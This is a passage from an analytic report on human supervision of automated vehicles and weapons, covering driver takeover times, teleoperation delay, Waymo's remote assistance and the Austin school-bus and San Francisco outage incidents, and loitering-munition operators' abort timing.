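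Stanton advised designers to plan for the full range of response times, because a limit based on the average leaves slow responders without enough time. Eriksson added that a limit taken from emergency studies, such as seven seconds, could make people swerve or brake harshly when they did not need to.

Drivers take over much faster in emergencies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. It cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases from the literature, in which study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and the overall average was 2.72 seconds. Typically, a minority of drivers take far longer than the rest. The review also found that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

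However, drivers may not yet understand the road at the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Liang and colleagues count a takeover as complete at the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel or pressing the brake beyond a small threshold. These times are only roughly comparable with those from the viewing experiments, because the tasks and people differed, but it is fairly clear that drivers act before they understand the road.

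| What the driver has done or can do | Approximate time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Look up from another task | 0.5 s | Lu and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| Put hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | Lu and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| Steer or brake deliberately | 2.7 s | Liang and colleagues |
| Check the mirrors | 3 s | Lu and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| Say how many cars are nearby | 7 s | Lu and colleagues |
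| Place those cars on a plan | 12 s | Lu and colleagues |
| Judge their relative speeds | 20 s or more | Lu and colleagues |
| Control the car as steadily as before | up to 20–40 s | Lu and colleagues, citing earlier work |

Drivers typically start steering several seconds before they could say how many cars surround them. A fast response is therefore weak evidence that the human backup works, and a company that measures only response time could reward operators for acting before they fully understand the situation.

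Studies disagree about how much warning is best. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one study in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning and most safely with 7, another that favoured 6 seconds overall, and a third in which awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds. Much of this disagreement probably comes from what each team measured, since a short warning makes people hurry. Liang and colleagues argue that more time helps only up to a point, because a driver who gets a request very early may mistake it for a false alarm.

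Real cars may give drivers far less time than any of these. In the road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two vehicles issued takeover requests only about half a second before leaving their lane. The table suggests that a distracted driver would barely have looked up in that time, and more training can't fix that.

A simulator participant who gets a request every 30 to 45 seconds expects the next one, unlike an operator in the fourth quiet hour of a night shift. But a participant who risks nothing may respond more casually than an operator who sees a real child in the road. These errors run in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out.

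### Delay and poor video

A remote driver also sees the road late. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten people steer a simulated robot along a set route with a joystick. The researchers delayed the steering commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100. As the delay grew, participants drove more slowly and strayed further from the route. The first significant drop in both speed and accuracy came between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

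Brain recordings changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in a way that earlier research links to higher mental workload. The participants seem to have kept up their driving for a while by working harder, which they might not be able to sustain through a long shift. Chen and colleagues suggest a maximum acceptable delay of 400 milliseconds because speed and brain activity changed little beyond it. This limit is odd because performance had already deteriorated by that point.

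Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, tested delay and video quality together. In a driving simulator, 25 people each completed five drives with scripted events such as a pedestrian crossing, a rolling obstacle and roadworks. Four of the drives combined an added delay of 100 or 300 milliseconds with video compressed to 500 or 2,000 kilobits per second. The fifth was a best-case drive with no added delay and video at 9,000 kilobits per second. Delay and compression each increased the drivers' workload and modestly worsened their driving.

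Participants drove within 2 km/h of their speed in the best case with 300 milliseconds of extra delay and the better of the two reduced video settings, but not with the poorer video. The simulator's own delay averaged 413 milliseconds, so every condition was already beyond the point at which Chen's participants got worse. The drivers may have adapted to that delay before the researchers added more, which could explain why the result looks milder than Chen's.

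The same speed is also less safe with a longer delay. At 50 km/h, a car covers almost 6 metres in 413 milliseconds and almost 10 in 700, so a driver who keeps that speed despite the longer delay has about 4 metres less in which to stop. Slowing down may be the sensible response, even though it looks like worse performance in the data.

The effect of delay also depends on the task. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues summarise a 2019 simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues, in which 150 milliseconds of delay did not significantly impair driving. A delay of 300 milliseconds clearly did, particularly when people had to steer between pylons, but drivers often tolerated it in simpler or slower tasks. Researchers disagree about variable delay. It did not consistently make driving worse in Neumeier's experiment, but according to the review *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous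 Vehicles*, long and variable delay makes remote driving nearly impossible.

Tests on real networks are more encouraging, but only at low speeds. *Cross-layer latency analysis for 5G NR in V2X communications* describes a trial over 4G and 5G in which network delay did not correlate strongly with drivers' performance. The researchers judged remote driving feasible below 40 km/h. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports a test in which a real vehicle took up to 750 milliseconds to follow a steering command, largely because of the steering system and not the network. The researchers considered it safe only below 20 km/h, a speed at which the car travels about 4 metres in that time. Laboratory tests that add delay only to the network would miss the steering system's delay, and a faster phone network would not remove it.

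Heavy video compression significantly lengthened reaction times in an experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, cited by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues. With milder compression, participants noticed that the picture was worse, but their reactions had not measurably slowed. Operators' complaints may therefore be a useful early warning of problems with a video link, even though Lu's participants were poor judges of how well they had understood a scene.

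These experiments leave the effect of frame rate open. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues held it at 20 images per second to isolate the effects of compression and delay, so their results can't show how driving with smooth but blurred video compares with driving with sharp video that stutters.

### Where to put the camera

Video narrows and flattens a scene, and moving the camera changes which part of the road is visible. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle* (Musicant, Botzer and Richmond-Hacham, 2024) compared a camera at a driver's eye level with one on the roof, 60 centimetres higher and tilted slightly down. The roof camera showed less of the horizon and more of the road beside the car, including the kerbs. In the experiment, 148 students drove about a kilometre through a simulated city with each view.

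Participants finished about 14 per cent faster with the roof camera than with the view from the driver's position, and found the drive less frustrating and less mentally demanding. The two views hardly differed in collisions (20 from the roof and 19 from the driver's position), hard braking or steering. The practice session used only the roof view, on the grounds that everyone already knew the other one, and this may have slightly favoured the roof camera.

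About one drive in eight ended in a collision, a very high rate for a kilometre of real driving. The students may have found the simulator difficult or taken risks they would not take with a real car. Either way, the experiment is useful for comparing the two cameras, but not for estimating how often remote drivers crash.

In *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026), eighteen people, mostly students, remotely drove a real car-sized vehicle around a course of cones in a car park. They had to park, make a tight turn, weave between obstacles and stop at a line. They drove the course once with camera video, once with a raised view built from a laser scanner (LiDAR), and once with the forward video beside a laser map seen from above. The scanner measures distances directly, so it can supply some of the depth information that video lacks.

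| Average result | Cameras | Laser scanner | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability score (out of 100) | 65 | 51 | 78 |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 43 | 48 | 35 |
| Lap time | 149 s | 168 s | 144 s |
| Distance from the stop line | 45 cm | 28 cm | 27 cm |
| Collisions per lap | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Participants rated the combined view as significantly more usable than either of the others. They also stopped closer to the line, on average, with either display that included the laser scanner. The laser picture alone was good for judging distance but poor for getting around, probably because dots don't show what an object is.

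The paper's summary claims more than its results support. According to the summary, the combined view produced faster laps than both other displays and maximised safety margins. However, laps were significantly faster only in comparison with the laser view, and collisions did not differ significantly between any of the displays. The researchers also removed about 7 per cent of the data as outliers so that extreme manoeuvres would not distort the statistics, but those manoeuvres may have been the most relevant to safety.

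Kuczma and colleagues set out to challenge an earlier study by Boker and Lanir, which found that a view from above sometimes made important features harder to notice. The 150 participants in the earlier study watched scenes but did not drive. The two results could both be right, since a map helps a driver place a car between cones but may hide a police officer's gesture. Results for low cameras also conflict. Musicant and colleagues cite two experiments with opposite findings on how well people judge distance from below normal eye height.

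The car-park test improves on most earlier work because it used a real vehicle, whose momentum and slow steering a simulator may reproduce badly. But the operators sat beside the course with a very fast video link, and the obstacles stood still, so the test can't show whether the combined view would help over a mobile network in traffic.

### Long shifts and several machines

None of the experiments described so far had people watch uneventful video for hours. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, introduced earlier for its touch cues, cites research in which attention drifted during long routine monitoring, which is consistent with the automation conundrum. But in its own experiment, the vehicle drove for only about ten seconds before a sound announced the hazard. Each trip in SWOV's study lasted about 45 minutes, but the participants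 were playing a game, so the study measured how people recover from distraction rather than how vigilance fades.

This gap has a practical cause. A realistic test would have someone watch for a whole shift and then present one hazard, which produces one measurement per person per day. Presenting a hazard every minute produces plenty of data but keeps participants alert. Short experiments are therefore likely to overstate how well people monitor.

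Within those limits, *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* gives some idea of how much harder drones are to supervise than cars. Its 18 participants watched four camera views as up to three other vehicles closed in. Hazards could come from eight positions around the car, all on one level, and from fourteen around the drone, at three heights. With cameras alone, the average awareness score was 21 for the car and 16 for the drone, and participants reported a higher workload for the drone.

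When the screens were off and only a vibrating vest indicated the direction of each threat, the score for the drone rose to about 22. People felt more aware with no picture at all, which is a reason to doubt the questionnaire behind these scores. The paper cites a comparison in which this questionnaire was more closely associated with confidence than with accurate knowledge. The vest's cues also all corresponded to real threats, so nobody had to deal with false alarms. On the questions about understanding, only the vest and cameras together scored significantly better than cameras alone.

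A stricter method is to freeze the simulation and ask people what is happening. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) did this five times in the first run of an experiment where one person supervised two ground vehicles. The researchers also made both vehicles need help at the same moment, the situation that limits how many machines a person can handle.

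*Introducing ROADS* (2025) describes an experiment in which each participant received one to four simultaneous requests from automated vehicles at roadworks. This tests how people work through a queue, which is a different skill from watching four vehicles at once. If each scene takes 7 to 20 seconds to understand, as in Lu's experiment, an operator would need 28 to 80 seconds to understand four unfamiliar scenes, in addition to the time needed to resolve the requests.

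The number of vehicles matters less than how often their requests coincide. If each vehicle asks for help once an hour, at random, and each request takes 30 seconds, an operator with 20 vehicles is busy for ten minutes in every hour. About one request in six then arrives while the operator is helping another vehicle. With 40 vehicles, it is about one in three. These averages no longer apply if a storm or a closed street affects many vehicles at once, as in San Francisco's North Beach. Interpreting a robotaxi company's staffing ratio therefore also requires knowing how many requests arrive simultaneously and what vehicles do while they wait. A car that can wait safely gives its operator time to help others, so a good automatic stop can partly make up for a shortage of staff.

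Extra camera views let operators see more but also give them more to search. In *Attune*, people watched two robots with three cameras each, and eye tracking showed that patterns of attention partly differed from person to person. *Attune* proposes that designers adapt a robot's behaviour to the person watching it, for example so that a robot on a routine errand doesn't draw attention away from one doing something risky. The study deliberately started with only two robots, so it provides little evidence about larger groups, such as ten.

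Alerts and explanations do seem to help once trouble begins. The vibration study cites earlier experiments in which explanations through several senses improved drivers' understanding during a takeover. In another, a warning that combined sight, sound and touch led to better takeovers than six other combinations. However, vibrating seats involved a trade-off between quick reactions and steady steering.

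### Operators who do not intervene

In all the takeover experiments above, people were told when to act. Kawai, Lala and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting*, first let the operator decide. Their system was an animated character that listens to a person talk, asks simple questions and makes sympathetic noises. A remote operator could hear the conversation, watch the speaker on video and click a button to take over the character's voice. In pilot experiments, the researchers told operators to step in whenever they felt the speaker had lost interest or the conversation was breaking down.

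Nearly half of the operators never stepped in, some even during long silences when the conversation had obviously failed. Users rated the supervised system no better than the one that ran alone. Kawai and colleagues suggest that the operators were unfamiliar with the system, felt it was rude to interrupt or couldn't tell when to act. The worry about interrupting is specific to conversation, but a vehicle operator might be similarly reluctant to stop a car full of passengers who think all is well. Hesitation may also occur outside conversation, since the novice in the robot-supervision study admitted afterwards that they could have acted earlier.

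The researchers then had the software prompt the operator for help if the speaker was silent for more than four seconds, gave two very short answers in a row, or had received a run of bland replies from the character. Each prompt showed which of these had happened. In 20 new eight-minute sessions, the operator took over a median of 4.5 times per session, usually speaking for only about three seconds. Four sessions had no takeovers.

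Users rated this version significantly higher than the fully automatic one for empathy and interest, but not for naturalness, timing or overall satisfaction. The number of takeovers had, if anything, a slight negative correlation with ratings, perhaps because conversations that were going badly triggered more prompts.

The pilot and the main experiment were not a controlled comparison, so they cannot show that prompts alone turned passive operators into active ones. One person operated the system in all 20 prompted sessions, knew the purpose of the experiment and could take over only when the software prompted it. Prompting therefore changed the operator's job as well as their willingness to do it, because the software now detected problems and left the operator to fix them.

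That division of work suits silences, which a clock can measure, but it loses the independent judgment that the human supervisor was meant to provide. When an error triggers no prompt, the operator has to step in unprompted, and the pilot results suggest that many operators might not.

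## Waymo's remote assistance and the Austin school bus

At Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, the software prompts a remote operator for help, as the software in Kawai and colleagues' conversations did. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, as the law requires, and sent a question about the bus to an operator in Michigan. The operator gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus while it was picking up children.

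### How a car gets help

Most public information about the process comes from the company itself. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) is an illustrated explainer, and a letter to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 gives more detail. Markey's office published the letter in one file with the replies of six other companies, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Waymo calls its remote operators agents. A request for help goes through five steps:

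1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as cones in an unusual arrangement, and its software sends a request. It may do so even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent with a certificate for that type of request.
3. The agent can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and look at a 3D picture of what the software has detected.
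4. The agent answers a question (for example, which lane the cones close), marks a lane as closed, asks the car to use a particular lane or proposes a path.
5. The software compares the advice with its own information and follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, the car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

The agent then returns to a pool and waits for a request from another car. Waymo's letter says that agents answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average and that the car usually resolves the question before anyone replies.

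Agents do not watch a car between requests, so they have not seen what led up to each scene. In the laboratory, people needed roughly 7 to 20 seconds to understand moving traffic. Many of Waymo's questions require less than that, but the company measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which may discourage them from rewinding the video when the answer seems obvious.

Waymo doesn't claim that remote assistance can prevent sudden collisions. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road between stopped vehicles. According to company figures reported in Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. She had minor injuries. A remote agent became involved only after the collision. The National Transportation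 Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, reports in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) that the agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Moving a car to the kerb after a collision needs care, as the Cruise crash of October 2023 showed.

Waymo's case for the safety of remote assistance rests mainly on the fifth step. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that agents give advice, which the software can reject. This protects against bad advice when an agent proposes a path, because the sensors can show whether something is in the way. The protection is much weaker when an agent answers a factual question, because the software sent the question when it was uncertain and may have little basis for rejecting the answer.

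### What happened on East Oltorf Street

The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a westbound school bus stopped to pick up students at about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather and daylight. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.

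Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, this time on the Waymo's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended, and the car behind the Waymo did the same. In all, the Waymo and five other passenger vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

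The NTSB report establishes the question, the answer and the order of events, but not what the agent's screen showed, how long the agent took or why the agent answered "No". Waymo's general account suggests that the agent had live video and could rewind it, but the company also says different requests come with different tools. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question. The NTSB report puts the events in that order but does not state that one caused the other.

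The agent may have missed the signals because a passing car hid the stop arms or because a flashing light was dark when the agent glanced at the picture. The prompt may also have contributed, because it combined two questions, so "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Better video would help if the stop arms were hidden, but it would not fix the wording of the prompt.

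Neither the lack of a US driving licence nor an outdated picture from a slow connection seems a likely explanation, though Markey's office has asked about both. The agent was in Michigan, and the agents known to lack US licences work in the Philippines. Waymo's typical delay to its US centres is about 150 milliseconds, and even a picture one second old would probably have shown the same signals, because the bus stood still long enough for four cars to pass. A frozen or badly degraded picture could have misled the agent, but the NTSB has yet to address that possibility.

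It is also not quite certain that the car moved because of the answer. The sequence of events strongly suggests that it did, but Waymo's cars had started moving again beside school buses before, in incidents that the company blamed on a software fault.

The agent had plenty of time to answer, because the car was stopped and had no passengers. The mistaken "No" sent the car past a bus that children were boarding, whereas a mistaken "Yes" would only have held up traffic briefly. Waymo could reasonably require a second agent to agree before a car passes what may be an active school bus, or keep the car stopped until its own sensors show that the stop arms are retracted.

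In Austin, the Waymo car had correctly stopped for the school bus, and a remote assistant's input apparently led it to drive on. In the Patriot shootdowns, by contrast, people failed to correct a machine's mistake. Whether a human check improves safety therefore depends on which errors it catches and which it introduces.

### The recall and the incidents that followed

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car passed a stopped bus in Atlanta. In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

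NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, traces the fault to a feature meant to keep cars out of the way of buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the way. Waymo identified 12 traffic citations related to this behaviour. It installed a correction between 5 and 17 November, so every affected car already had it when the company filed the recall on 10 December.

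Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) describes a letter of 20 November in which the Austin school district counted five more incidents that month, after software updates. The district's lawyer wrote that one car had passed a bus while a student was still in the road. Some of those cars may not yet have had the final correction, but that can't explain the January incidents. By the end of January the district had documented 23 violations, according to Blad, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The explanation in the recall would not cover any Atlanta violation before the August release.

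The district asked Waymo to stop operating when school buses were running. Restricting the cars' hours would have protected the children without relying on a software fix or an alert agent. Waymo refused. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports the company's defence that its cars pass thousands of school buses safely each week, had hit nobody in these incidents and do better than human drivers. Human drivers had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year in the district. The five human drivers who passed the bus on 12 January also suggest that the problem is common, but a fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter, which these totals don't provide.

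The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 25 March 2026, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Both statements can be true if the later incidents happened mainly during the winter, or if some of them led to no citation.

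The recall report does not mention remote agents. Its correction stops the software from giving traffic flow priority over a school bus, but it can't stop an agent from giving a wrong answer. The NTSB's findings on probable cause may help show how many of the later incidents followed an agent's reply. CBS News reported that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, says it could take up to 24.

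### What the companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent questions about remote assistance to seven companies that operate driverless vehicles. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by his office, summarises their answers. The table combines that report with the companies' letters, and the delays it lists are one-way.

| Company | Where agents work | Reported delay | Can agents drive the vehicle? |
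|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines) | No, apart from an unused 2 mph tool |
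| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms | No |

Markey's office treats the variation in delay as a serious danger, citing Neumeier's experiment on remote driving, but acknowledges that nobody has established what level is dangerous for remote assistance. The extra 100 milliseconds of delay to the Philippines matters little when a stationary car waits several seconds for an answer.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, half of them in the Philippines, though the known error came from Michigan. The agents in the Philippines must hold a Philippine driving licence, and Waymo trains them on local American road rules. No other company in the survey had a similar policy, although Motional exempts a few agents who can't get a licence because of a disability. Agents who answer questions about American traffic need to know American rules. A licence is one way to show this, but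 a test on school buses would be more direct.

Working conditions differ too. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo's listed shifts last nine hours, and agents can log out when tired. The company withdraws an agent's certificate after a mistake until the agent has retrained. In 2025 it also paid for an outside audit, of a kind it believes no competitor had tried. The certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that its practices followed an industry guideline. The audit is evidence of orderly procedures, but it doesn't show how often agents give wrong answers.

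All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo argued that the number of requests would mislead people, because the cars resolve most of them without an answer, and that competitors could learn from it. The first argument is a reasonable objection to publishing the number of requests. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, and that figure would leave out requests that had no effect on the plan.

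The frequency of requests matters because even careful agents make mistakes. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week. If agents answered one request per 100 miles and got one answer in 10,000 wrong, they would give four wrong answers a week. At one request per 10 miles, they would give 40. Most would probably be harmless, but the public can't tell which request rate is closer to the real one, or whether either is close.

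The companies also assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. His office rightly cites the Austin bus as evidence against this. Waymo's software may well reject a path that leads into a cyclist, but in Austin it followed an answer from remote assistance that led it past a school bus. The NTSB mentions no obstacle in the vehicle's way.

### Tesla's agents can drive

Tesla's agents can give advice and move a car short distances forwards or backwards. Unlike Waymo's, they can also take direct control after every other option has failed. Tesla's letter says that such control starts from a standstill, requires a connection check and has an enforced limit of 10 mph.

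At that speed a car covers a little over 2 metres in half a second. The limit is below the 20 km/h that researchers considered safe in the 5G test with a slow steering system. Tesla's limit is therefore sensible, though the company did not disclose the delay its agents work with. Tesla also gives up a safeguard that Waymo emphasises, because its agents can steer the car directly instead of only advising it.

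Tesla accepts this because an agent can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it, which Waymo's agents often can't do. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance near the Austin shooting in 2026, a police officer had to get in and drive it away. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent in the United States move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 no one had used it outside training.

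### When San Francisco lost power

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced these checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. In a later filing to California's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said that the cars wait until an agent has dealt with the request. This qualifies its assurance to Markey that the cars don't depend on agents, because some cars needed an agent to leave a junction, even though they don't need one to avoid a collision.

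By Waymo's account, the cars coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level and agents fell behind, so cars stood at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. But Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, told a hearing in March that problems with the cars had begun almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

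Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) summary of the hearing, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, a figure that seems to count stops as cars. After over 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. But people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. The transportation authority also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

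The telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City staff called it 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Remote assistance and the emergency line, which were both supposed to resolve obstructions, slowed down when the city most needed them.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Assume that each request occupies an agent for 30 seconds, so that one agent can answer 120 an hour:

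70 agents × 120 requests = 8,400 answers an hour

3,000 cars × 6 requests = 18,000 requests an hour

The second line assumes that Waymo's whole fleet of about 3,000 cars is on the road and that each car sends a help request every ten minutes. The backlog then grows by 9,600 requests an hour. After one hour, the agents would need almost 70 minutes to clear it even if no new requests came in. Keeping up would take at least 150 agents. With 70, the system can keep up only if each car sends requests less often than about once every 21 minutes, and queues would form before requests reached that rate.

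The example shows how a shortage arises but doesn't reconstruct what happened in San Francisco. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If every crossing had produced one 30-second request, 70 agents could have handled 7,000 requests in 50 minutes. So the backlog must have had other causes, such as requests bunched into a short period, repeated or slower requests, demand from other cities, or too few agents with the right certificate. The figure of 70 agents dates from February, and Waymo has not said how many were working that evening.

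Waymo's figures imply about 43 cars per agent, although the company declined to give a ratio at the hearing. That ratio is a poor guide to agents' workload in a power cut, when hundreds of cars need help with the same question at once. The cars' positions also matter, because robotaxis blocked one another, and Stanford CIS points out that agents may struggle to clear a jam if the system treats each car separately.

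Waymo's remedies mainly reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote staff. It can now mark an area as having no power, so that cars there need fewer confirmations, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an internal alert. These measures are probably better than hiring enough people for the worst hour of the year, but they address a kind of emergency that has already happened. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake might damage roads and the mobile network as well as the traffic lights, so cars might need more remote help when it is harder to request.

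### Rules on remote assistance

In a March 2026 report, Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. Markey urged federal safety officials to investigate the companies' practices, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). NHTSA can already attach conditions in particular cases. Zoox, whose robotaxi needed an exemption from federal vehicle rules, told Markey that the exemption expressly permits remote guidance and requires training and reporting.

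California had gone further by then. Zoox referred in its letter to state rules on training remote assistants, and Nuro wrote that the Department of Motor Vehicles reviews assistants based in California and adds them to the company's permits. The utilities commission defines a reportable "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo at first claimed that its figures for the power cut were confidential, then released them voluntarily. It also told the commission that the episode raised no safety or reliability issue requiring new rules.

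Another California law, AB 1777, covers how driverless vehicles deal with emergency services, including orders to keep cars out of an emergency area. At the March hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the 50 minutes city staff had spent on hold with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. That limit applies to calls from emergency services. A similar limit on how long a car may block a junction while it waits for an agent would address the San Francisco failure more directly. Such a limit would not have helped in Austin, and might even have encouraged the agent to answer "No" too hastily.

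## Loitering munitions and the operator's video feed

A robotaxi that needs help can stand still until somebody answers, but a loitering munition can only circle until its battery or fuel runs low. Bode and Watts (2023) define loitering munitions as expendable uncrewed aircraft that can use sensors to hover over a target, detect it and explode into it. Armed forces have used them in Libya, Syria, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. In many designs, the operator watches through the aircraft's camera, picks the target on a screen and can still call off the attack seconds before impact, though jamming can prevent this and some designs never allowed it.

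### From launch to impact

A soldier typically launches a small loitering munition from a tube or catapult. It unfolds its wings, flies to the search area and circles there, sending live video by radio to the operator's tablet or control station. The operator searches the video, sometimes with software that highlights possible targets, and marks one. The munition then tracks the marked object from frame to frame, or the operator steers by hand. The munition dives, and a fuse sets off the warhead at or just before impact.

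AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade munitions, advertises a "wave-off" command that breaks off the attack so that the operator can circle again or choose another target. The command has to arrive while the aircraft still has room to turn away:

last distance for calling off = speed × (link delay + time to decide + time to turn away)

Suppose a munition dives at 40 metres per second with a total link delay of 0.3 seconds. An alert operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the aircraft needs 1.2 seconds to pull clear. The operator must notice the problem at least 120 metres from the target, 3 seconds before impact. If the operator needs 7 seconds instead of 1.5 because something new in the scene takes that long to understand, as counting the cars did in Lu's experiment, the distance grows to 340 metres.

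### What the camera shows about consequences

The picture changes a great deal during those seconds. The table assumes the same speed and a camera that covers 30 degrees from side to side with 1,280 pixels.

| Distance to target | Time to impact | Width of the scene in view | Width covered by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 25 s | 536 m | 42 cm |
| 500 m | 12.5 s | 268 m | 21 cm |
| 120 m | 3 s | 64 m | 5 cm |

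At one kilometre, a person is about one pixel wide in the video feed. The operator can see a vehicle but probably can't tell whether the person beside it is carrying a rifle or a shopping bag. At 120 metres, the same person is about ten pixels wide, which might be enough to recognise a child, but by then the operator has to decide at once. Heavy video compression would delay recognition further.

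Zooming in lets the operator see detail sooner. With a 10-degree view, each pixel covers 14 centimetres at one kilometre, but the picture is only 175 metres wide, so the operator can't see a bus approaching from 200 metres away.

The operator also has to imagine how far the explosion will reach. If fragments are dangerous up to 15 metres from the impact, the wide view at 120 metres covers the whole danger area, but the zoomed view is too narrow at 21 metres across. People can also move into the danger area before impact. Someone 20 metres from the target who runs towards it at 3 metres per second for the last three seconds is 11 metres away when the warhead explodes. Neither view shows a person indoors or under a roof.

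Watching for longer before the dive can reveal some of these people. An operator who has watched a house for an hour may have seen a family go in, which an operator who arrived two minutes ago would have missed. But a munition that can fly for 15 minutes and takes 10 to reach the house has at most five left for watching. A separate reconnaissance drone can keep a wide view for longer, and it still shows the area while the munition dives.

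Operators can misread even a clear video feed. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused. Human operators made most of those errors. Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, expects recognition software to reduce them. It may well do so for tanks and aircraft, which have distinctive shapes, but correctly identifying a tank does not establish who is standing next to it.

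### Weapons with no video check

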